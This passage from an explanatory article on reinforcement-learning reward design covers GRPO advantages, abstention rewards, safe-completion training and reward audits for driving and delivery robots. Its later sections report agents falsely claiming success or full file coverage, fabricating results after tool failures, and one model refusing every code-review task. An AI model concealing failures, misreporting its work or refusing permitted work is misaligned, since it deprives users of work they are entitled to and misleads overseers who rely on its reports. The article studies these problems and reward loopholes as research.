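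Knox and Stone first tested heavy discounting as a remedy. With feedback averaging +0.5 per step, the extra praise needed for finishing falls from 49.5 at γ = 0.99 to about 1.2 at γ = 0.7, and to zero at γ = 0. But at γ = 0, the trainer has to teach every move and can't just reward the result.

Knox and Stone's second remedy, in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), was to make the task continuing. When the robot reached the goal, it returned to the start, and later praise still counted. A general tendency to praise therefore favoured no policy over another, just as adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy in a continuing task. Robots performed well at every discount factor below 1. At γ = 0.99, they could also learn where the goal was instead of only a sequence of moves, which helped when the grid changed.

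These results depended on a program that could update its estimates for all 30 squares about 40 times per step. In larger tasks, most algorithms mainly update states near the agent. When Knox and Stone imposed a similar limit, performance fell even in the continuing version, apparently because the trainers praised generously. Before its estimates reflect the larger reward further away, an agent may settle into a nearby loop that has earned praise.

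## How do rewards for success and failure shape language models?

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action, the whole answer is an episode, and the reward usually arrives once, when the answer is complete. Adding a constant to that reward gives every answer the same bonus, so it doesn't favour long answers over short ones. The designer's definition of success and failure still affects whether the model guesses, refuses or admits that it is stuck.

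Many models learn from questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems or code with tests. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same question, the program scores them, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

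Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The advantage is the answer's reward minus a baseline, which here is the mean reward of a group of answers to the same question. The program calculates this mean instead of learning it, so adding the same amount to every reward immediately raises the baseline by that amount and leaves the advantages unchanged. For example, if a model gives eight answers to a question and only two are right, the right answers have positive advantages and the wrong ones have negative advantages, as long as right answers earn a higher reward than wrong ones.

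| Reward if right, if wrong | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, −1 | −0.5 | 0.866 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0, −1 | −0.75 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Rewarding success, penalising failure and doing both therefore train the model in exactly the same way. Without the division, rewards of 1 and −1 would double every advantage compared with rewards of 1 and 0, but the advantages' signs and relative sizes would stay the same.

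### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight answers are wrong, each reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero. A larger penalty doesn't change this, because eight rewards of −100 also average −100. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) notes that this holds at any reward scale. Every advantage is also zero when all the answers are right.

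If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, a group of G answers is all correct or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. The table shows this probability for groups of eight.

| Chance of a right answer | Share of groups that teach nothing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |

Groups in which every answer receives the same reward are common. In one run described in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026), 54.75 per cent of 800 groups were entirely wrong and 14.5 per cent were entirely right. *EP-GRPO* (2026) found that all answers in a group received the same reward on 58.77 per cent of training steps in a run on maths problems. The share rose from 53.6 per cent early in training to 61.8 per cent late in training.

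Safety training can stall in the same way, since rewards don't vary within a group in which every answer is unsafe. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), GRPO produced no learning with 30 prompts but did with 1,000. The paper suggests that the larger set contained more groups with mixed results, although it didn't report in how many groups all the answers got the same result.

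DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong and draws new questions. This avoids wasted updates, but the model still learns nothing from questions it never gets right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, suggests either this filtering or a reward with a range of values. For example, the reward for a coding task could be the share of tests that a program passes, so two failed attempts can earn different rewards.

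Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Without the division, the advantages in a group with one right answer in eight add up to 1.75, ignoring their signs, which is 44 per cent of the total for a group with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. With the division, they add up to 5.3, which is 66 per cent of the corresponding total.

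### Adding a third outcome

With only two outcomes, "I don't know" has to count as right or wrong, and graders usually count it as wrong. Suppose a model gives two right answers, two "I don't know" answers and four wrong ones. The table shows the advantages before dividing by the standard deviation.

| Reward if right, "I don't know", wrong | Mean | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
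| 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1, 0, −1 | −0.25 | +1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |

Abstaining earns 0 in both rows, but training discourages it in the first and encourages it in the second. The rows differ only in the penalty for a wrong answer, which lowers the mean reward.

With rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, the mean is below zero whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, so abstaining scores above the mean. If the model improves and gives four right answers, two "I don't know" responses and two wrong answers, the mean rises to 0.25, and abstaining gets −0.25 after the mean is subtracted. The same rewards therefore encourage the model to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and to answer those it usually gets right.

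A third outcome also lets the model learn from some groups with no right answer. If seven answers are wrong and one is "I don't know", the abstention gets +0.875 and the wrong answers get −0.125 each. But if the model never abstains, all eight answers are wrong and the model again learns nothing from the group.

### Penalties that make guessing unprofitable

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025) argue that models state falsehoods with confidence partly because of tests that give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know".

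Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. They propose a penalty for wrong answers and a statement of it in the question. If a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t, the penalty should be

t/(1 − t)

This formula is the attempt threshold from the section on failure penalties, solved for the penalty. A threshold of 90 per cent, for example, needs a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 per cent, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of about 67 per cent.

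They want the question to state the threshold because otherwise nothing indicates how cautious the model should be. One model could then do well at every level of risk by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses prompts of this kind to test 11 leading models, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a 100-point penalty, answering is worthwhile only if the model's confidence is above 99 per cent.

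The argument about guessing proves which strategy is best under a scoring rule, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from scoring. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some errors arise when a model first learns from text, before any reinforcement learning. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

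*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of a third outcome in training. It used GRPO to train two small models on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The next table shows CRAG results for Llama 3.1 8B with access to retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Imitating correct answers | 50.7% | 0% | 49.3% |
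| GRPO: 1 if right, otherwise −1 | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| GRPO: 1 if right, 0 for "I don't know", −1 if wrong | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

The model trained with a two-outcome reward gave the most correct answers but almost never abstained. Adding a third outcome halved the share of wrong answers and lowered the share of correct ones by 3.7 percentage points. On hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, the three-outcome model abstained 84.5 per cent of the time.

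Right answers fell more when the model had no documents to consult. For Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over four sets of questions, the third outcome cut wrong answers from 70.6 to 12.9 per cent, but it also cut right answers from 28.6 to 18.6 per cent.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Chance of being right needed to answer | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
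|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, using a score equal to the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. But that score also counts an abstention as 0, so it favours the model trained with that reward. If an abstention counted as half a point, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer in the intended use.

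*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Teaching a model to abstain by example can make it abstain far too often on unfamiliar tasks. R-Tuning, one of the methods Wei and colleagues used for comparison, trained the model to write "I don't know" for questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. On school-level maths problems, which it had not been trained on, this model abstained 91.3 per cent of the time and got 2.4 per cent right. The model trained with three outcomes got 84.6 per cent right.

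### Learning only from successes or only from failures

GRPO learns from right and wrong answers together. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studied them separately by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 maths problems, with eight answers to each. One version learned only from right answers, each with a reward of 1, and another only from wrong answers, each with a reward of −1.

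They measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while Pass@256 also depends on how much the attempts vary. The table gives results on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on the 2025 AIME, a harder competition with 30 problems.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
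| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with successes at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training on failures alone raised accuracy on MATH almost as much as GRPO and kept the variety of the original model's answers. Training on successes alone also raised accuracy, but given 256 attempts at each problem, the model solved fewer problems than it had before training. The differences on AIME at 256 attempts are less convincing, because GRPO and failure-only training are only one problem apart, or 3.3 percentage points.

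Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by looking at a single token. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 60 per cent, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent, and B and C both lead to right answers. The table shows the direction and relative size of the change to each score.

| What happens | A | B | C |
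|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes A, gets the answer wrong and receives −1 | −0.24 | +0.18 | +0.06 |
| The model writes B, gets the answer right and receives +1 | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.03 |

Penalising choice A when it fails lowers its score and raises the scores of the other choices in proportion to their current probabilities. Rewarding choice B when it succeeds raises its score but lowers that of C, even though C is also a good choice. If B is rewarded repeatedly, the model settles on one way of solving the problem. Likewise, in the earlier example with three levers, positive rewards made the agent repeat its first choice, while negative ones made it try the others.

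Failure-only training also barely changes the probability of a token when the model is nearly certain of it, which protects basics such as grammar. It stops changing answers to a question once the model no longer gets that question wrong.

Training only on failures relies on the model already having good alternatives. When a wrong token becomes less likely, its probability shifts to other tokens that were already likely, which may be no better. Later work found that this training fails on some models.

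Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models:

- **Qwen2.5-7B-Math:** both kinds of training improved the model, but less than DAPO, which uses right and wrong answers together. With 32 attempts, failure-only training matched DAPO.
- **A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1:** this model had already learned to reason from a stronger model's answers, and either kind of training alone made it worse.
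- **Qwen3-8B-Base:** training on successes alone led the model to guess answers without working them out. Training on failures alone brought no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text.

Tang and colleagues agree that rewarding successes narrows the range of answers, while penalising failures preserves it. *EAPO* (2026) found the same pattern on open-ended questions. The best balance between the two is uncertain. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Math, Tang and colleagues got the best results when they gave successes half the weight of failures, whereas Zhu and colleagues gave them a tenth.

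*ResRL* (2026) gives another reason not to rely too much on failures. A wrong answer often shares many steps with a right one, such as setting up the correct equation before making an arithmetic mistake. Penalising the whole answer also makes those good steps less likely. Right answers offset this less when they carry little weight, and the paper notes that gains in accuracy on a single attempt may be limited.

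### Why wrong answers can grow longer

GRPO can favour long wrong answers even though the reward doesn't depend on length. The original version averages over the tokens in each answer, which divides the answer's advantage by its length. In the earlier example with two right answers in eight, each token receives the following share of its answer's advantage.

| Length of answer | Share per token if right | Share per token if wrong |
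|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | +0.0173 | −0.0058 |
| 1,000 tokens | +0.0017 | −0.0006 |

When training averages over the tokens in each answer, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers more strongly than long ones. Among right answers, it favours short ones. Liu and colleagues identified this bias and found the same averaging in all five open-source versions of PPO that they checked.

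Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the length of each answer, and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. They kept growing with GRPO even after improvement had slowed, but this growth was much smaller with Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test problems substantially shorter, with no loss of accuracy.

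DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an influential model from early 2025, wrote longer and longer answers as it trained, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reason more deeply. Liu and colleagues argue that the averaging may explain part of the growth. It can't explain all of it, since answers also grew longer with Dr. GRPO, the corrected method. Dr. GRPO also changed two things at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

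*RL in Name Only?* (2025) likewise found that models trained on right and wrong answers wrote more than models trained only on right ones. Tang and colleagues saw the same contrast between failure-only and success-only training, but explain it differently. In their account, penalising wrong tokens doesn't encourage a model to be brief, so the model can try longer chains of reasoning.

The length bias could have distorted comparisons between learning from successes and learning from failures. To check this, *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated its comparison with the corrected method and found the same pattern of differences in performance.

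### When refusing is the safest answer

A penalty for harmful answers can make a model refuse too much. If a harmful answer gets −1 and everything else gets 0, refusing every request guarantees the highest possible reward, just as staying put lets an agent avoid a penalty for failure. A reward for helpful answers gives the model a reason to respond, but refusing still earns more on average when the expected penalty outweighs the expected reward.

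OpenAI used to train its models to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either comply fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how this can make a model too permissive or too strict. They asked OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance, using two wordings. It answered fully when the request read like an engineering problem and refused when it sounded more suspicious.

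Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead of the request. One grader scores its helpfulness, h, and another its safety, s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

An answer can count as helpful if it does what the user asked, or if it explains a refusal and offers a safe alternative. Suppose a request has both legitimate and dangerous uses, and the graders give these scores.

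| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions with some details left out | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General overview and where to get proper training | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Refusal with no explanation | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The overview gets the highest reward. A bare refusal is safe but earns little, so the model can't do well by refusing everything.

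Multiplication also limits the penalty for harm, since the reward never falls below zero. If the safety grader wrongly passed the full instructions 70 per cent of the time, their expected reward would be 0.7, more than the overview's 0.6. The formula therefore relies heavily on an accurate safety grader. Subtracting more than a third of a point whenever the grader caught the violation would give the overview the higher expected reward.

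Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear and left them about as safe otherwise. Among safe answers to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. Some improvement was expected, because bare refusals score lowest on that scale and safe alternatives earn credit, much as they do under the training reward.

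People who judged the answers without seeing OpenAI's policy also preferred the new approach. They rated 90 per cent of its answers safe, compared with 87 per cent for refusal training. They found the new approach more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and refusal training more helpful in 30 per cent, and the rest were ties.

OpenAI used safe-completion training in GPT-5. On prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new reward may account for only part of the difference.

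*ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes so that refusals include explanations and constructive suggestions, without changing what the model refuses.

Excessive refusal still occurs. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (September 2026) reported in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused all of the study's three code-review tasks: an audit of a billing service, a check of some infrastructure settings and a decision on whether a payments service was ready for release. The study doesn't establish whether the model's training rewards caused the refusals.

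### Why admitting failure may earn nothing

When a model is rewarded for solving the task, it gets the same reward for a failure whether it admits the failure or hides it. A model that writes "this solution doesn't work" beside a wrong answer gets the same reward as one that presents that answer as correct.

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of rewarding only correct solutions to an arithmetic puzzle, in which a model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to report its failures, then trained it with GRPO using this reward. They repeated this training 20 times.

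The trained models solved between 34 and 49 per cent of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26 to 90 per cent. They claimed success in 9 to 28 per cent of failures. The average admission rate changed little, from 68 per cent before training to 63 per cent afterwards, and ten of the 20 models admitted more failures than the original. The reward therefore didn't consistently teach the models to hide failure. Whether they admitted it depended largely on chance, and even tiny differences in how the computer rounded numbers could change the outcome.

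GRPO can also directly discourage admissions of failure. The model admits failure only in answers that fail, so in a group that also contains right answers, the admission shares the failed answers' negative advantage. Feng and colleagues found this in all 517 relevant groups. When they exempted the words of the admission from this penalty in a small pilot, the rate of admission rose by 19 percentage points on average. Large differences between training runs remained, however, so the penalty can't fully explain them.

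The simplest solution is to reward honest reports of failure, as *TruthRL* does for "I don't know". In separate coding tests, Feng and colleagues found that rewarding these reports could increase or restore them as long as the model still reported failures occasionally, since otherwise there were no reports to reward.

They also tried to preserve honesty without rewarding it, by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed answers. This halved the variation between runs on the puzzle, but the model solved fewer puzzles. In a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, the penalty cut false claims of success from 27 to 14 per cent of failures, and the model solved slightly more puzzles. Feng and colleagues found less variation in some other model families.

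### Graders that accept false claims

The incentive is worse when the grader can be fooled. Suppose a failed task earns 1 if the grader believes a false claim of success, and −L if it doesn't, while an honest admission earns 0. If the grader believes the claim with probability a, lying has a lower expected reward only when

L > a/(1 − a)

This is Kalai and colleagues' formula with the chance of being right replaced by the chance of fooling the grader. Deterring a lie that fools the grader half the time requires a penalty above 1, and deterring one that works nine times in ten requires a penalty above 9. With no penalty, lying has a higher expected reward whenever it has any chance of working.

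*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) suggests that fooling a grader is often easy. The paper studied agents that carry out tasks in simulated personal apps, where a program can inspect the database to see what happened. Among agents that explicitly signal when they have finished, 75.8 per cent of failures came with a false claim of success. Language models acting as judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the task was complete. Training on rewards from such a judge could reinforce false claims.

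Smyth and colleagues found that leading agents also skip work and conceal it on tasks they can complete. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, all small enough to read in full. The agents missed at least one file in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, even though a file counted as covered if the agent saw a single line unique to it. In 80.4 per cent of these incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap.

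Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of complete reviews, at 47 per cent, but falsely claimed full coverage in 39 of its 53 incomplete reviews. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

Smyth and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what graders reward. That would fit their results, since a model may earn the same reward for a confident report without the effort of reading another file. But they tested finished models without examining how companies had trained them, so the link to rewards remains a hypothesis.

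Other evidence points to causes outside training. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studied agents whose tools, such as a search or a database query, had failed. In 10 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on the prompt, the agents invented either a result or a reason for not giving one. This happened mostly when the tool's response didn't clearly signal an error. Adding one sentence to the instructions to tell the agent how to report a failure reduced the rate about tenfold. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) likewise found far fewer unsupported claims when agents followed a structured rule for reporting evidence. Both improvements came from changing the instructions, without new rewards or training.

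## How can a reward function be checked before it is used?

A designer can find many faults in a reward function without training an agent, by writing down a few possible episodes and adding up the rewards in each. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used this method on reward functions from self-driving car research in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They examined 19 papers, most from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten of them more closely, asking their authors for missing details.

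They devised eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Bonuses for how to drive instead of for outcomes, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping, and none of the 8 studied closely discussed a guarantee |
| 2. Order of preference | A worse drive has a higher return than a better one | 7 of 9 failed |
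| 3. Tolerance of risk | Driving beats staying parked at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 failed |
| 4. Loopholes | Trained agents show bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No catastrophic cases, one mild one |
| 5. Missing outcomes | The reward leaves out something that matters | 10 of 10 failed |
| 6. Redundant terms | Two terms count the same outcome | No count given |
| 7. Trial and error | The designers adjusted the reward until the agent did well | All 8 teams that described their process |
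| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the endings or the length of a step | 9 of 10 failed |

The count for missing outcomes comes from the journal version. There, Knox, Allievi, Banzhaf and colleagues (2023) compared the rewards with their own list of what matters in driving, such as fuel use and passengers' experience. They call this exercise highly subjective.

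The shaping terms included bonuses for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes or leaving the centre of the lane. The habits they encourage usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. In the mild loophole, a racing agent similarly stayed near the middle of the track instead of taking the best line, because its reward favoured the middle.

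### Crashing halfway or staying parked

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, without discounting and with some assumptions about speed and distance. Seven of the nine gave the crashing car the higher return. The table shows two of those seven, followed by the two that passed.

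| Task | Crash halfway | Staying parked | Successful drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

In the first two tasks, the reward for progress over half a drive outweighs the penalty for crashing. The CARLA reward adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage, so a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress offsets the damage penalty.

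### How many crashes make driving as good as parking?

A reward can put a crash below staying parked and still favour a very dangerous driver. The third check looks for the indifference point, the chance of success p at which setting out and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

This is the attempt threshold from the section on failure penalties, with the three returns read off a finished reward. For the intersection,

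p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

Driving therefore has the higher expected return unless the car crashes on more than 16.5 per cent of its attempts, or about one in six. To convert this into distance, Knox and colleagues count p/(1 − p) successful drives for each crash, plus the half drive that ends in the crash. With a route of 0.02 kilometres,

distance per crash = (0.835/0.165 + 0.5) × 0.02 = 0.11 km

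The crowd-driving reward was the strictest of the nine, with an indifference point of one crash every 1.02 kilometres. (The paper prints a crash return of −515.71 for this task, but its formula gives the −2,342 in the table, which also leads to the published distance.)

Knox and colleagues compared these distances with police-reported crashes in the United States. They estimated the crash rate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old by multiplying the rate for drivers of that age, who crash most often per kilometre, by 37. A car at the crowd-driving reward's indifference point would crash 2,000 times as often as this drunk driver. That implies about one crash every 2,000 kilometres for the drunk teenager and one every 74,000 kilometres for a sober one.

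The comparison is rough because police reports miss many minor collisions and the simulated routes consist almost entirely of difficult stretches. One of the nine tasks was a racing game, to which road safety standards don't apply. But these problems are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

The result also depends on the total penalty for staying parked. At the intersection, a parked car loses 0.01 per step until a 20-second limit. Some versions of the task had a 60-second limit, which would lower the return for parking to −3. If the other returns stayed the same, driving would then have a higher expected return than parking even if 35 per cent of attempts ended in a crash.

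With the 20-second limit, matching the drunk teenager would require a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10, and matching the sober one about 6.7 million. With a penalty that large, an untrained agent would probably learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept this objection but argue that the reward for the real task shouldn't depend on how good the current driver is. They suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or starting with a smaller penalty and raising it to its full size during training.

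Similar faults have persisted. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that when an obstacle blocks the road, the penalties for waiting can add up to more than the penalty for hitting it. Nine of the papers they reviewed left comfort out of the reward. They call for a standard way of validating rewards.

### What happens when experts design by trial and error

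Most designers test a reward by training an agent with it, watching what the agent does and adjusting the numbers. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92 per cent had designed their latest reward this way.

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people do it. All of them had research experience or training in reinforcement learning, and they included 17 doctoral students and seven advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. If the agent doesn't eat on one step, it is hungry on the next. It can't eat while thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 per step. The aim is for the agent to be hungry on as few of the 200 steps as possible.

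Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have worked with any of the available algorithms. But 97 per cent of participants added something to it, such as a reward for not being thirsty.

Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it kept the agent fed as well as possible. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. This means 53 per cent of the experts submitted a reward that was wrong for at least some layouts.

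One participant chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

Each number looks reasonable as a judgement of how good that condition is. But the best policy is to drink forever, because the agent can collect 0.3 on most steps by staying at the water, while a long walk to the food risks thirst and a reward of −1 per step. Of the 30 participants, 83 per cent reasoned about how good each condition was, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate. People who praise a robot in real time make a similar mistake.

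A reward chosen by trial and error can also be fitted to one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger during training. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship). In a smaller test with 107 rewards, changing the algorithm gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.25.

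Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test replaced the algorithm and settings that each participant had chosen. The study also used only one small task. Even so, the study shows that good results with one algorithm are poor evidence that a reward describes the task correctly. Adding up returns by hand avoids this problem because it involves no learning algorithm.

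### Auditing a delivery robot's reward

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel 200 metres through an office building. The draft reward is 20 for delivering the parcel, −0.1 per step, −5 for a crash, and 1 each time the robot passes any of four checkpoints. A delivery or a crash ends the episode, which has a time limit of 200 steps.

Before calculating anything, the designer ranks five episodes. A quick delivery is best, followed by a slow one. Loitering and driving in circles come next and are equally bad, and a crash is worst. The table gives the undiscounted returns under the draft reward function and two repaired versions.

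| Episode | Steps | Draft | First repair | Second repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick delivery, four checkpoints | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Slow delivery, four checkpoints | 100 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Loitering at the start | 200 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Circling through one checkpoint every four steps | 200 | 30 | −19 | −19 |
| Early crash, no checkpoints | 10 | −6 | −51 | −4,001 |

Under the draft reward function, circling scores highest because 50 bonuses are worth more than a delivery. An early crash also scores higher than loitering, because it avoids 19 in step penalties and the crash penalty is only 5. The first repair therefore limits each checkpoint's bonus to once per episode and raises the crash penalty to 50. The behaviours then rank as intended, apart from a harmless difference of 1 between circling and loitering.

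The first repair still fails the test of risk. The indifference point is (−20 + 51)/(20 + 51) = 0.437, so setting out is worthwhile even if the robot crashes on 56 per cent of its trips, or roughly once every 200 metres. If the designer wants the robot to stay put when it would crash more than once in 100 trips, or once every 20 kilometres, the return for a crash must be 99 × 40, or 3,960, below the return for loitering. A penalty of 4,000 achieves this. As at the intersection, the designer would have to raise the penalty to this size gradually, or limit the crash rate directly.

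The designer should also repeat the calculation with the discount factor used in training. At γ = 0.99, with evenly spaced checkpoints, circling under the draft returns 12.7 in 200 steps, less than the 13.5 from a quick delivery. But if the learning program correctly treats the time limit as a truncation, it also counts the bonuses that the robot could collect afterwards, which raises the value of circling to 14.6 and makes it the better choice again.

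### Turning the comparison into a score

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of comparison into a score from −1 to 1, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If there are no ties, it is the number of pairs of episodes on which the person's ranking and the reward's ranking agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. In the delivery example, the designer has a preference in nine of the ten pairs. The draft agrees with six of these preferences and disagrees with three, so it scores (6 − 3)/9 = 0.33. Both repairs agree with all nine and score 1.

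The score reflects views on acceptable risk only if the list includes gambles. In an example by Muslimani and colleagues, a successful drive returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, which is a sensible order. But a driver who succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked. Most people would presumably rather stay parked, so adding this driver to the list lowers the score from 1 to (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

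In a test with 11 practitioners, people who could see the score picked the better of two rewards 93 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent without it. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained with these rewards landed on the target 63 per cent of the time if the designer had seen the score and 20 per cent if not. Designing a reward was still difficult with the score, and designers who saw it adjusted the weights 44 times on average. Each group had only five or six people, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

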